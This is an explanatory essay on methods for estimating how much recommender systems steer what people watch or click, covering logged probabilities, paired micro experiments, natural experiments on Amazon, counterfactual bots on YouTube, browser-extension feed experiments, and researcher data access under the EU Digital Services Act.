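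Kallus and Uehara prove that, under the Markov assumption, the lowest achievable squared error in estimating total reward grows at most with the square of the number of periods. Without the assumption, it generally grows exponentially unless the old and new rules are very similar. This result applies to every well-behaved estimator that doesn't use some further assumption, so better software can't solve the problem. Their own estimator combines the frequency ratios with a model that predicts future outcomes from the current state and action, and it converges on the right answer if either the ratios or the model is correct.

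The frequency ratio requires a complete state. An analyst could include a user's whole history in the state, but Kallus and Uehara point out that the ratio then equals the original product of weekly weights, so the gain in precision disappears. The state must also include the platform's memory, since the chance of each recommendation depends on earlier ones. If the state omits something relevant, such as a person's habit of baking every December, the frequency ratio can be wrong, even though it is far more precise than the product. The product remains valid for such people if the probabilities are logged correctly, but it is very imprecise.

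Stronger assumptions make still more precise estimates possible. In *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019), Kallus and Uehara show that one sufficiently long record can be enough, even from a single user. Users must respond in the same way throughout, the recommender must follow the same rule, the influence of the starting point must fade, and the frequency ratio must stay bounded. If engineers retrain a recommender every day, it is unlikely to follow the same rule over a record of several years.

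### Recording one item that the user did not see

Large catalogues create a different problem, because the probability of showing any particular item is tiny and takes a lot of computation to calculate. Athey and colleagues propose that platforms add only two things to each record: an item the recommender could have shown but didn't, and the ratio of the two items' probabilities. They call these data "logged counterfactual exposures".

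Each record then describes a "micro experiment", an experiment on one person with a known alternative. No two people need to have had the same pair of items. To learn about a feature, such as whether a video is about baking, the analyst keeps the pairs in which one item has the feature and the other doesn't. If both items were equally likely to appear, the effect is

$$\tau = E[y \mid \text{baking shown, other item not}] - E[y \mid \text{other item shown, baking not}].$$

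Suppose the recommender first picks two candidates for each of 1,000 users and then tosses a coin between them:

| Candidate pair | Users | Hours next week if shown baking | Hours next week if shown the other item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two baking videos | 400 | 5 | |
| One of each | 200 | 3 | 2 |
| Two other videos | 400 | | 1 |

Users who saw baking averaged 3.4 hours more than those who didn't (4.6 versus 1.2). Among the 200 users with mixed pairs, the difference is one hour, which is the true effect for them.

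Unrecorded influences on which two candidates are chosen don't bias the comparison. Marta's new oven may be why a baking video became one of her two candidates, and it will also affect how much baking she watches later, but it can't influence the coin toss between the candidates. People with new ovens are therefore equally common on both sides of the comparison, even if the log contains nothing about ovens.

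When the odds are unequal, the analyst weights each record by the inverse of the shown item's probability within the pair. If the baking video has a probability of 0.00003 in the whole catalogue and its alternative 0.00001, their probabilities within the pair are 0.75 and 0.25, so the weights are 1.33 and 4. Ordinary inverse-probability weighting would give weights of about 33,000 and 100,000.

These weights are right if the system first selects a pair and then chooses between the two items at those odds. Athey and colleagues also suggest a version for chatbots, in which the developer generates a second response and calculates the weights from the probabilities of both. This version doesn't work if the chatbot generates the two responses independently and always shows the first one. In that case, either response was equally likely to come first, however improbable it was by itself, so the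 weights should be equal.

Some systems don't report probabilities but allow an analyst to rerun them. If a user saw a baking video, the analyst can repeat the selection for that user until baking has come up five times. If this takes 20 runs, the estimated weight, or inverse probability, is 20/5 = 4. Athey and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average. The analyst has to rerun the same system that the user saw recommendations from. Companies often keep old versions of language models available, but recommenders may change too frequently for this to work. A simple check is whether baking was actually shown to about 30% of the users for whom the reruns pick it 30% of the time.

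### What the averaged effect means

Athey and colleagues call their quantity a "conditional treatment-averaged causal effect". It averages over users, as most estimates do, and also over the pairs of items that the algorithm produced. The baking videos in those pairs may differ from the alternatives in more than topic. Suppose a baking topic adds 0.2 hours of viewing and a cheerful presenter adds 0.1. If cheerful presenters are 50 percentage points more common among the baking videos, the averaged effect is 0.25 hours.

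A platform deciding whether to show more of its existing baking videos would want the 0.25, since the presenters come with the videos. A researcher studying whether the subject itself draws people in would want the 0.2. The researcher could get closer to 0.2 by keeping only pairs in which the presenters were equally cheerful, but there would be no such pairs if the recommender always varied subject and cheerfulness together.

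The estimate also applies only to people with mixed pairs. In the example, that excludes 80% of users, including everyone whose candidates were all about baking. A regulator worried that a feed traps its keenest viewers would most want to study those people. Counting the uniform pairs as cases with no effect would not fix this, because it would shrink the estimate from 1 hour to 0.2 hours.

The evidence for the method is mathematical so far. Athey and colleagues analyze a linear model in which a system picks the two loan appeals that best match each person's preferences and shows one at random. As the system relies more on a trait missing from the data, the estimate from a regression that adjusts for the recorded traits becomes less accurate, while the estimate from comparisons within pairs doesn't change. They report no test on a real platform's logs.

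Their model does suggest a warning sign for ordinary analyses. An appeal that a person never saw can't have affected their decision. If its features still help predict the decision in a regression, the regression is picking up how the system selects appeals.

A more basic limit for the study of steering is that a micro experiment measures only how someone responds to one item instead of another. Athey and colleagues take the probabilities in each pair as given and say that their argument "does not confront history-dependence". In the running system, a micro experiment could recover the one-step effect of 0.2, but not what happens when a recommender keeps pushing the same subject while reacting to the user's answers. To study ten weeks of pushing, an analyst would have to combine ten micro experiments per user, and with even odds in each, the weight would again be 1,024.

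### Why platforms should record their predictions

Platforms may have reason to log more than the items on the screen. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, a recommender that predicts a user is interested in baking may show them more baking videos, which can increase that interest.

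Take the simple case

$$y = g(x) + \alpha\,\hat y + \xi,$$

where $x$ is what the company knows about a person, $\hat y$ is its prediction, and $\alpha$ is the prediction's influence. If the data don't include $\hat y$, a model trained on $x$ will absorb the old predictions' influence and treat it as part of the person's nature. When the company switches to a new predictor, the model's average squared error rises by $\alpha^2$ times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. More training data from the old system can't reduce this.

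Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore train a second model on both $x$ and $\hat y$, an approach they call "predicting from predictions". This second model can forecast the effects of a new predictor before anyone deploys it. But they prove that recording the predictions isn't enough if $\hat y$ is a fixed function of $x$ and the analyst knows nothing more about how the two affect the outcome. People with the same $x$ then get the same prediction, as under the fixed rule $u_t = 0.8\,x_t$.

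They demonstrated the failure with census data on income and simulated outcomes. With a fixed linear predictor, the second model attributed everything to the prediction and nothing to people's characteristics, even with 200,000 records. It forecast the new predictor's effects less accurately than a model that ignored predictions altogether. When they added random noise to the deployed predictions, the second model did about as well as one trained directly under the new predictor. Even a little noise was enough at that sample size. (They identify two routes that need no noise, but these depend on assumptions about how the effects of $x$ and $\hat y$ combine.)

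The theory assumes that predictions don't change $x$ and that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else. The first assumption can hold for a single round of recommendations, but it fails in the next round because what the user watched has become part of $x$.

### Deterministic feeds, costs and tiny probabilities

Many feeds score the candidates and show those with the highest scores. Every item shown has a logged probability of one, so there is no randomness to record. Recording the runner-up doesn't help, because it had no chance of appearing. Athey and colleagues explicitly rule this out. Arguing for better logging therefore partly means arguing for changes to how such recommenders work.

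The random changes to recommendations can be small if the platform has many users. Suppose the recommender in the running system added a random amount to each user's recommendations in week 2 and logged it. To estimate the effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.02, an analyst would need about 4,400 users if the added amount had a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation were only 0.1, users would hardly notice the additions, but the analyst would need about 425,000 users. A major video service could easily include that many, but a small one could not. The analyst would also learn only the effects of small changes, and real users may respond differently when a subject disappears from their feed.

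Deliberate randomness raises some of the same ethical questions as experiments without consent. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that a lender would have to assign interest rates at random, which regulation prevents. Choosing at random between two videos that a recommender rates as equally suitable is much easier to defend. Where a platform already makes such random choices, recording them exposes nobody to anything new.

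How much computation and storage logging needs depends on what the platform records. The Bing team recorded the random number that went into the system. They knew its distribution, so they didn't have to compute the probability of each possible page. Logging a pair requires close analysis of only two items, and recommenders that work in stages often already store a list of candidates. For a chatbot, generating a second response doubles the computation for the sampled conversations, though the developer can do this later in a cheaper batch. These options all need less storage than a full record of Facebook's ad auctions would, but they work only if the system contains a random step.

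Very small probabilities are harder to deal with. Working with pairs helps when both items are rare but about equally likely, though not when the recommender strongly prefers one of them. Athey and colleagues suggest leaving out users whose probabilities are too extreme. With a cutoff of 5%, no weight can exceed 20, but the estimate no longer covers anyone whom the recommender shows baking more than 95% of the time. Discarding only the extreme weights, as at Bing, keeps the original question but leaves a possible error that grows with the share of cases discarded. To learn what would happen to the most heavily targeted users if their feeds changed, an analyst needs the platform to change some of those feeds and provide access to the resulting log.

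## The case for measuring from outside the platform

Most researchers can neither change a platform's recommendations nor read its logs. They can still separate the recommender's influence from users' tastes if something other than taste changes what people see. Sometimes an outside event does this. Otherwise, researchers can make the change themselves with automated accounts or software on a volunteer's computer.

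### A rush of visitors to one product

Amazon's product pages list other items under the heading "Customers who bought this also bought". Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, estimate how many page views these lists cause. They call a click a "convenience click" if the shopper would have found the item anyway.

Their data came from 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their browsing history. Between September 2013 and May 2014, these people made 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million Amazon products. A code in each web address showed whether the visitor had arrived through a search, a recommendation or some other route.

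The researchers looked for days when visits to one product suddenly jumped while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed steady. Suppose a television programme features a bread oven, and the oven's page recommends a baking book:

| | Ordinary day | Day of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the oven's page | 100 | 1,100 |
| Direct visits to the book's page | 20 | 20 |
| Clicks from the oven's page to the book | 12 | 42 |

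Because direct visits to the book didn't change, the programme probably didn't make people more interested in the book itself. The recommendation therefore caused the additional clicks, and the causal click rate is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{change in recommendation clicks}}{\text{change in visits to the oven}} = \frac{42-12}{1{,}100-100} = 3\%.$$

At that rate, the recommendation causes at most 3 of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day. The other 9 are convenience clicks.

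The programme serves as an instrument because it affects clicks on the book only by sending more people past the recommendation. Many events don't meet this condition. For example, when the writer George Saunders appeared on a television show to promote a new book, viewers may have become interested in his older books too. Unlike many assumptions about instruments, this condition can be partly checked, because the data include direct visits to the recommended products.

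Sharma and colleagues found 4,774 sudden jumps in traffic to individual products on Amazon, each at least five times the product's normal traffic. In 4,314 of them, direct visits to the recommended products varied by no more than 30% of the size of the jump. From these they estimated a causal click rate of about 3%, and concluded that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks would have happened anyway. Recommendations accounted for about 30% of all product views on Amazon. If the same share of those views would have happened anyway, recommendations caused roughly 8% of all product views. In an earlier experiment with 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site, recommendations had a similar effect, raising page views per user by 5% to 9%.

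The 75% is a minimum only if people who arrive during a surge in traffic click on recommendations as readily as other visitors do. Someone who has come to buy the oven they saw on television may ignore the rest of the page, making recommendations look less influential than they usually are. Requiring steady demand for the recommended products also tends to select ones that attract little interest. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers the estimate of the recommendations' influence, and that e-books are over-represented among the products with sudden jumps in traffic.

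The lists in the study were also the same for every visitor, so a personalized feed could have a larger or smaller effect. An additional page view by itself is not evidence that a recommendation steered what people consumed the following week. The book's recommendation could cause many visits without making anyone more interested in baking.

### Bots that copy a real person

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, studied whether YouTube leads people to more partisan videos than they would otherwise watch. They built bots, programs that log in to YouTube and play videos automatically, and trained them on viewing histories from the research company Nielsen's panel of 87,988 American desktop users.

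The main experiment used 125 histories of 120 videos each. Heavy viewers of far-right channels are rare, so the researchers deliberately included many of them. For each history, four bots with separate accounts watched the same first 60 videos, giving YouTube the same information about each bot. One bot then copied the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed simple rules:

- play the top video in the sidebar;
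- play a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar;
- play a random video from the top 15 on the homepage.

Each video received a partisanship score based on its channel. Scores averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and higher scores meant further to the right. The researchers defined a user's "preference" as the score of the videos the user had watched minus the score of the videos a rule-following bot watched.

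The difference was positive for all three rules. In a regression that controlled for the kinds of videos in each history, the baseline was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for random homepage videos. Each far-right video among the first 60 added 0.002 to 0.003, so 30 of them would increase the difference by about one standard deviation. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist videos. A further experiment with viewers of far-left videos produced similar results. For the heaviest partisan viewers, following YouTube's recommendations therefore led to less partisan viewing than their own choices did.

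Bots can't show how a person would have responded to the recommendations, because a bot plays whatever its rule selects and has no interests that could change. In the running system, researchers could use bots to measure how strongly the recommender responds to viewing and how long its memory lasts, but not how much a person's interest carries over from week to week or how much recommendations add to it. Under the fixed rule, for example, a bot that copied Marta's viewing would get the same recommendations whether the steering effect on real people was 0, 0.2 or 0.5.

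Another problem is that the real history a bot copies already contains the influence of earlier recommendations. A bot copying Marta's third week, for example, would also copy the half of her viewing that recommendations caused. The researchers' definition counts all of this history as the person's experience before subtracting the rule-following bot's score. The experiment is therefore good evidence that passively following YouTube's recommendations did not lead to more extreme videos, but weaker evidence for Hosseinmardi and colleagues' conclusion that viewing mostly reflects individual preferences.

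Bots are better suited to studying the recommender itself. In a second experiment, bots copied the histories of 44 heavy viewers of far-right videos and then switched to the history of a centrist viewer. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, whether the bot had first watched 30 or 120 videos from the partisan history. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after a longer partisan history. A few far-right recommendations remained after 90 centrist videos.

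This is direct evidence of the platform memory that Cheng and colleagues' method depends on. The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, so it is harder to say how long this memory lasts for people.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) uses a similar design to study TikTok. An automated account signals interest in a topic, then signals disinterest, and later stops signaling disinterest, with 200 videos in each phase. Like the forgetting experiment, this measures how the feed responds to a user but not the feed's effect on the user.

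Researchers can study people's responses by giving volunteers an imitation of the platform. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, participants watched or skipped a political video and then chose their next one from four real YouTube videos. One version of the recommender mostly offered videos from the same political side as the last one watched, while the other offered an equal mix. The researchers controlled the recommendations but let participants choose freely among them. However, each participant chose at most five videos in a single session, which leaves little time for habits to form.

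### Rearranging search results

A browser extension is a small program that can change a web page before the user sees it. With the user's consent, researchers can use one to run an experiment on a platform they don't control. The platform sends its normal page, and the extension randomly chooses whether to rearrange it or leave it alone. This is like random assignment within the platform's own system, except that it happens on the user's computer.

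Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used a browser extension to measure how much a search engine can redirect people by changing the order of its results. The Google Shopping case motivated their study. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved competing services down the results and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

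More than 80 people used the extension for up to five months and made about 57,000 searches. For each search, the extension chose an arrangement at random, such as swapping the first two results or the first and third. On Google, moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than 50%. On pages where Google normally shows ads or shopping boxes, those elements and a lower position together reduced clicks by 66%.

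These effects give a lower bound on Google's performative power, which for search is

$$\mathrm{PP} = \sup_{a\in\mathcal A}\;\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} E\,\bigl|z_{a_0}(q)-z_a(q)\bigr|.$$

Here $Q$ is a set of searches, $a_0$ is the current arrangement, and $\mathcal A$ contains the alternatives considered. The outcome $z$ is 1 if the person clicks on the result that normally comes first, and 0 otherwise. The formula averages the size of the change in $z$ over all searches and takes the largest average that any alternative could produce.

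Even for a single alternative, an experiment gives only a lower bound on how much individual behavior changes, because it compares group averages, in which opposite changes cancel out. Suppose a new arrangement makes 30 people in 100 stop clicking on a result and 10 others start. The click rate falls by only 20 percentage points, although 40 of the 100 people changed their behavior.

Performative power depends heavily on which actions the investigator counts. In the running system, a platform that could add or remove up to one unit of recommendations would have a power of 0.2 over the following week's viewing. If it could add or remove up to two units, its power would be 0.4. An investigator therefore has to justify the list of actions as well as measure their effects.

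Researchers can also calculate a lower bound on a platform's power to influence its users from an earlier natural experiment. *Performative Power* (2022) uses a study of search ads, which found that the first slot got 0.0048 more clicks per display than the second. That is 21% of the second slot's average click rate, so a search company can noticeably change which ads people click by moving an ad from the second slot to the first.

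A platform that strongly affects its own users can still have little power over a market if few customers use it. *Performative Prediction* gives the example of a shop that gets 80% of its search referrals from Google, 70% of them while the shop ranks in the top two results. If a lower ranking halved those clicks, the shop would lose 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 28% of its search referrals. The loss would be much smaller if few customers used Google or if Google's users paid little attention to the ranking.

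The search experiment measures people's immediate response to a page of results. People who search for a bread oven already want one, and the order of results mainly affects where they look. The experiment doesn't show that search results change what people want. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also had few participants, and too few searches on Bing to estimate the effects there precisely.

### Reranking social media feeds

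Extensions can run longer experiments on social media, where the platform chooses most of what people see, without them searching for it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American users of X for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Their extension sent each feed to a server, where a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

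People in the reduced-exposure group saw 91% fewer of these posts than their controls. They warmed towards the opposing party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, while people who saw more of the posts cooled by 2.5 degrees.

The evidence about consumption is less consistent. The 2024 paper found no significant effect on time spent, sessions, reposts or likes. In the published version, according to ScienceBlog, people with less exposure to hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they responded to a slightly larger share of the posts they saw. Any effect on use was therefore small enough that detecting it depended on the analysis.

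A much larger experiment gave clearer results. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 consenting users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feed or one of five alternatives between September 2024 and February 2025. The alternatives included promoting constructive posts, promoting them while demoting hostile ones, and adding news from reliable sources. A browser extension could reorder, delete or add posts before they appeared, and it recorded 196 million items that users saw.

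The five alternatives together had these average effects on daily use:

| Platform | Change in active time per day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 minutes |
| Reddit | −0.20 minutes |
| X | +0.32 minutes |

The alternatives also reduced the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the opposing party by 1.5 degrees. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that got more news or posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues point out that the increase on X is hard to reconcile with the idea that its normal ranking maximizes time spent there.

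The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a user who spent less time on Facebook there might have spent more on a phone. The sample included only people who agreed to install the extension, kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, 7,709 didn't meet the other two conditions. Stray and colleagues found no evidence that the treatments affected who dropped out, which supports the comparison between groups but doesn't make the sample typical of all users.

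An extension also leaves the platform's own recommender running. If the extension removes a post, the platform may record that the user saw and ignored it, and adjust later recommendations accordingly. Even small changes can cause a large response, as in the sleep campaign that Luo and colleagues studied, which altered at most one recommendation in 400.

In the running example, suppose an extension adds one unit of baking recommendations in week 2, and the recommender's memory includes only recommendations it chose itself. Viewing rises by 0.2 in week 3, just as it would if the platform had added the unit. In week 4, the increase is 0.132, rather than the 0.232 it would be if the platform had added the unit, because the extra unit isn't in the recommender's memory. An extension can therefore measure the one-step effect correctly but misestimate the effect over several weeks if the platform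 changed its recommender.

Some platforms offer a setting that lets researchers avoid this problem. X users can choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other in 2023. People they moved to the algorithmic feed used the platform more and became more likely to follow conservative activist accounts. Because X itself supplied both feeds, its recommender could respond normally. The experiment shows the effect of the algorithm as a whole, but not which of its choices mattered.

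Researchers have more control on open platforms, where they can replace the whole recommender. *Open Platform Field Experiments* suggests changing the interface as well, such as by showing Bluesky posts as a long-form blog. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. Researchers who run the recommender can also log every item it shows and the probability of showing it.

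### What the law lets researchers see

Outsiders could do much more with records of what platforms showed people. Platforms have sometimes provided data voluntarily, but they can withdraw it. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter ended free access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.

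In the European Union, the Digital Services Act now gives researchers a legal route. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. These rules cover roughly 25 services. The Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act provides two kinds of access to platform data. The first, under Article 40(12), lets researchers ask a platform directly for data that are already public. According to the European Commission (2025), researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and request only what they need to study "systemic risks" in the EU. These risks include harm to minors, elections and fundamental rights. Public data can show what people posted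 and how many others liked it, but usually not what appeared in a particular person's feed.

Article 40(4) covers data that are not public. A researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, for "vetted" status and access to specific data. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that applicants must first consider whether public data would be enough. The regulator in the country where the platform is established decides, although researchers can apply through their own country's regulator. The platform may then provide the data through a programming interface or a secure environment for analyzing them.

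The law leaves a lot of room for dispute over what researchers can request. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither Article 40 nor the delegated act that sets out the detailed rules defines "data". Platforms tend to interpret the word narrowly, as aggregated and anonymized datasets they have already prepared. Aggregated data would be of little use for research on steering, because the methods in the previous sections require linking what each user saw to what that user did next.

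Researchers have a strong argument for requesting records of what users saw, since platforms hold these records and they bear directly on whether recommendations create systemic risks. The case for requesting the probability of each recommendation is less clear. Article 40 requires platforms to provide access to data "they hold", in the words of Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission Adopts Rules on Researcher Data Access under the DSA* (2025), and a platform doesn't hold these probabilities if its recommender never calculates them. Access to existing data also doesn't let researchers make a platform randomize its feed, so even a complete log could lack overlap.

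The process has been slow so far. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is a first-hand account of a research team's request for TikTok data, submitted through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two of the team's members had previously taken part in a pilot project on how to run the procedure. The Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026 that the application had failed on five of seven points, including proof of the members' status as researchers, the team's independence from commercial interests and its ability to keep the data secure.

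Citing a Commission official, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that researchers had submitted almost 50 requests under Article 40(4) by 20 May 2026, and that none had yet obtained access. The official said the process was improving as guidance and support among applicants developed. On 19 May, the Commission and national regulators had met with platforms to help get the first requests under way (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

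## Whether the log contains everything that drives later choices

A researcher with a full record of recommendations and viewing would still have to judge whether anything missing from it drives what people watch next. Random assignment protects an estimate from bias caused by missing facts, and so does a correctly logged probability, at least for a single recommendation. The method that Cheng and colleagues propose lacks this protection, so it relies more on the researcher's judgement.

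In the running system, that method relies on the recommender's memory of week 1, so any direct link between week 1 and week 3 biases the estimate. The error is 2.5 times the size of the link, because a unit of week 1 viewing changes week 2's recommendations by only 0.4 units.

### What can be missing

Each row below adds to the running system one influence that the log doesn't record. The true effect is 0.2 in every row, and the auditor adjusts for week 2's viewing as before. These are worked examples, not published results.

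| What is missing | Change to the running system | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting habit | Each unit of viewing also adds 0.1 units directly two weeks later | 0.45 |
| A stable interest | Each user has a fixed extra amount of viewing every week, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across users | 0.34 |
| An interest that grows unseen | Each unit of recommendation also adds 0.1 units of viewing directly two weeks later | 0.40 |
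| News that lasts | A tenth of each shock carries over into the next week's shock | 0.035 |
| A fact that only the platform has | It shifts week 2's recommendations by a random amount with variance 1, and a tenth of that amount also adds to week 3's viewing | 0.29 |
| Lasting news that the platform reacts to directly | A tenth of each shock carries over, and each unit of shock also adds 0.5 recommendations at once | −0.08 |

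Platforms often have information that nobody else has. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, note that even automated systems at technology firms depend on features that nobody logs. An outside auditor usually has less data than the firm. For example, a video service might use searches on a sister site but leave them out of the data it hands over.

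Some gaps in the log do not bias the estimate. A random mood in week 3 only adds noise. A platform that reacts directly to news causes no bias if the news is over within the week, because week 2's viewing then already reflects everything about the news that matters later. It even helps if a hidden fact shifts recommendations and has no other effect on viewing. In the fifth row, without the extra viewing in week 3, the estimate would be exactly 0.2 and the auditor would have about ten times as much variation in recommendations to work with.

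### One extra week of memory

The lasting habit is the simplest failure to follow through. Suppose that Marta's first week of baking affects her third week directly, perhaps because she has started keeping a sourdough culture that needs feeding. The consumption rule becomes

$$x_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + 0.2\,u_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_{t-2} + \xi_t.$$

The recommender follows the same rule as before, so $u_2 = 0.8\,x_2 + 0.4\,x_1$. Solving for the first week's viewing gives

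$$x_1 = \frac{u_2 - 0.8\,x_2}{0.4} = 2.5\,u_2 - 2\,x_2,$$

and putting this into the consumption rule for week 3 gives

$$x_3 = 0.5\,x_2 + 0.2\,u_2 + 0.1\,(2.5\,u_2 - 2\,x_2) + \xi_3 = 0.3\,x_2 + 0.45\,u_2 + \xi_3.$$

A regression of $x_3$ on $x_2$ and $u_2$ returns 0.45. It would return 0.25 even if recommendations had no effect. The two-stage estimator has the same error. Marta and Tom both watched 0.66 units in week 2, but her expected viewing in week 3 is now 0.18 higher than his instead of 0.08. The extra 0.10 comes from her habit, but the auditor divides the whole 0.18 by the 0.40 difference in recommendations.

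Habits can also hide an effect. If people tire of a subject, and each unit of viewing directly reduces viewing two weeks later by 0.08 units, the estimate is zero even though the true effect is still 0.2.

Weak platform memory makes the estimate more biased and less precise. If platform memory were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the same sourdough habit would add 2.5 to the estimate instead of 0.25. Data from more users would make up for the lost precision but would not reduce the bias.

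The log of these three weeks contains no sign of the problem. Each of the following systems produces exactly the same joint distribution of viewing and recommendations in weeks 1, 2 and 3:

| Direct effect of viewing two weeks ago | Persistence | One-step effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | 0.66 | 0 |

Adding $x_1$ to the regression doesn't help, because it leaves no differing recommendations to compare.

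A fourth week of data lets the auditor adjust for a longer viewing history. The recommendations in week 3 are $u_3 = 0.8\,x_3 + 0.4\,x_2 + 0.2\,x_1$, so users with the same viewing in weeks 2 and 3 still get different recommendations because of week 1. If the auditor predicts week 4's viewing and adjusts only for week 3's, the estimate is 0.38. Adjusting for week 2's viewing as well brings it down to the true value of 0.20. A change that large suggests that the shorter history was inadequate. The usable variation in recommendations is smaller than it was a week earlier, so the auditor needs about four times as many users for the same precision.

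The fourth week is enough only because the recommender still uses viewing from week 1, which by then no longer directly affects what users choose. If viewing from three weeks ago also had a direct effect, the auditor would need a fifth week. The recommender has to use older viewing than any that still directly affects users' choices, and the auditor has to know how far back that direct effect goes.

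When old recommendations, rather than old viewing, directly affect later choices, no amount of extra history helps. Control engineers found this ambiguity in closed loops fifty years ago.

### News that lasts more than a week

Related shocks act like a habit with the opposite sign. If a share $\rho$ of each shock carries over, week 3's viewing includes $\rho\,\xi_2$. The week 2 shock is the part of week 2's viewing that did not come from week 1, so $\xi_2 = x_2 - 0.66\,x_1$. The carried-over shock therefore adds $\rho\,x_2 - 0.66\,\rho\,x_1$ to week 3, and the second term acts as a direct negative effect of week 1. With $\rho = 0.1$, the error is $-0.066/0.4 = -0.165$, so the estimate falls to 0.035.

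An auditor who knows that news lasts can build it into the model. In the running system with $\rho = 0.1$, substituting the recommender's rule gives

$$x_t = 0.76\,x_{t-1} - 0.05\,x_{t-2} + 0.08\,u_{t-2} + e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the new part of each shock. The log reveals these three coefficients, and the auditor wants three numbers: carry-over, persistence and the one-step effect. Unfortunately the equations have three solutions.

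| Share of each shock carried over | Persistence | One-step effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 0.87 | 0.06 | −0.21 |

All three solutions produce identical logs, however many weeks the auditor collects, but the auditor could use outside knowledge to choose among them. If search data or press coverage suggest that most stories fade within days, the third solution is implausible. Choosing between the first two would require knowing fairly precisely how fast news fades.

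### Adding to the recorded state

Recording more history can make the log more complete, but adjusting for more history leaves less overlap. An estimate that adjusts for a short, slightly incomplete history may therefore be more accurate than one that adjusts for the full history. Cheng and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 256 users and three periods. Consumption and recommendations in the first period directly affected consumption in the third, which breaks the Markov assumption, and the recommender also reacted to older consumption. The researchers varied the strength of these older links from zero to 1,000 times that of the ordinary ones. They compared the two-stage estimator, which ignores the older links, with double machine learning, which adjusts for the earlier history.

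When the older links were no stronger than the ordinary ones, the two-stage estimator had the smaller error as long as the system tracked at least 8 kinds of consumption. When the older links were ten or more times as strong, it had the smaller error only with about 77 kinds or more. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the Markov assumption is usually the better choice unless data are plentiful and the violations are severe.

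Beating a method that adjusts for the complete history was easier than it sounds, because the simulated recommender had no random element. That left the method almost nothing to compare, so a competing method could have a smaller error that was still large. We can also learn little from the simulation about an auditor with millions of users and a handful of categories, the usual situation for anyone with a real platform's log, because there the imprecision mostly disappears and the bias remains.

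### Testing whether the past still matters

Part of the Markov assumption can be tested statistically. If the current state and action contain everything relevant, older records shouldn't improve predictions of the next state. In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) test this with two machine-learning models. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the previous state and action from the current ones. If the assumption holds, the two models' errors are unrelated, so related errors mean that the past contains information about the future that the current state and action lack. The test uses transformed versions of the variables, so it can also detect nonlinear relationships.

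An analyst can use the same test to choose how much history to include, starting with one period and adding another until the test no longer rejects the assumption. Shi and colleagues tried this on eight weeks of hourly records of blood glucose, meals, exercise and insulin from six people with type 1 diabetes. The p-values for histories of one to four hours were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so they chose four. Of the ten history lengths they tried, four hours also produced the insulin policy with the highest estimated value, though eight hours came close. With only six patients, a p-value of 0.068 is modest evidence that a fifth hour adds nothing.

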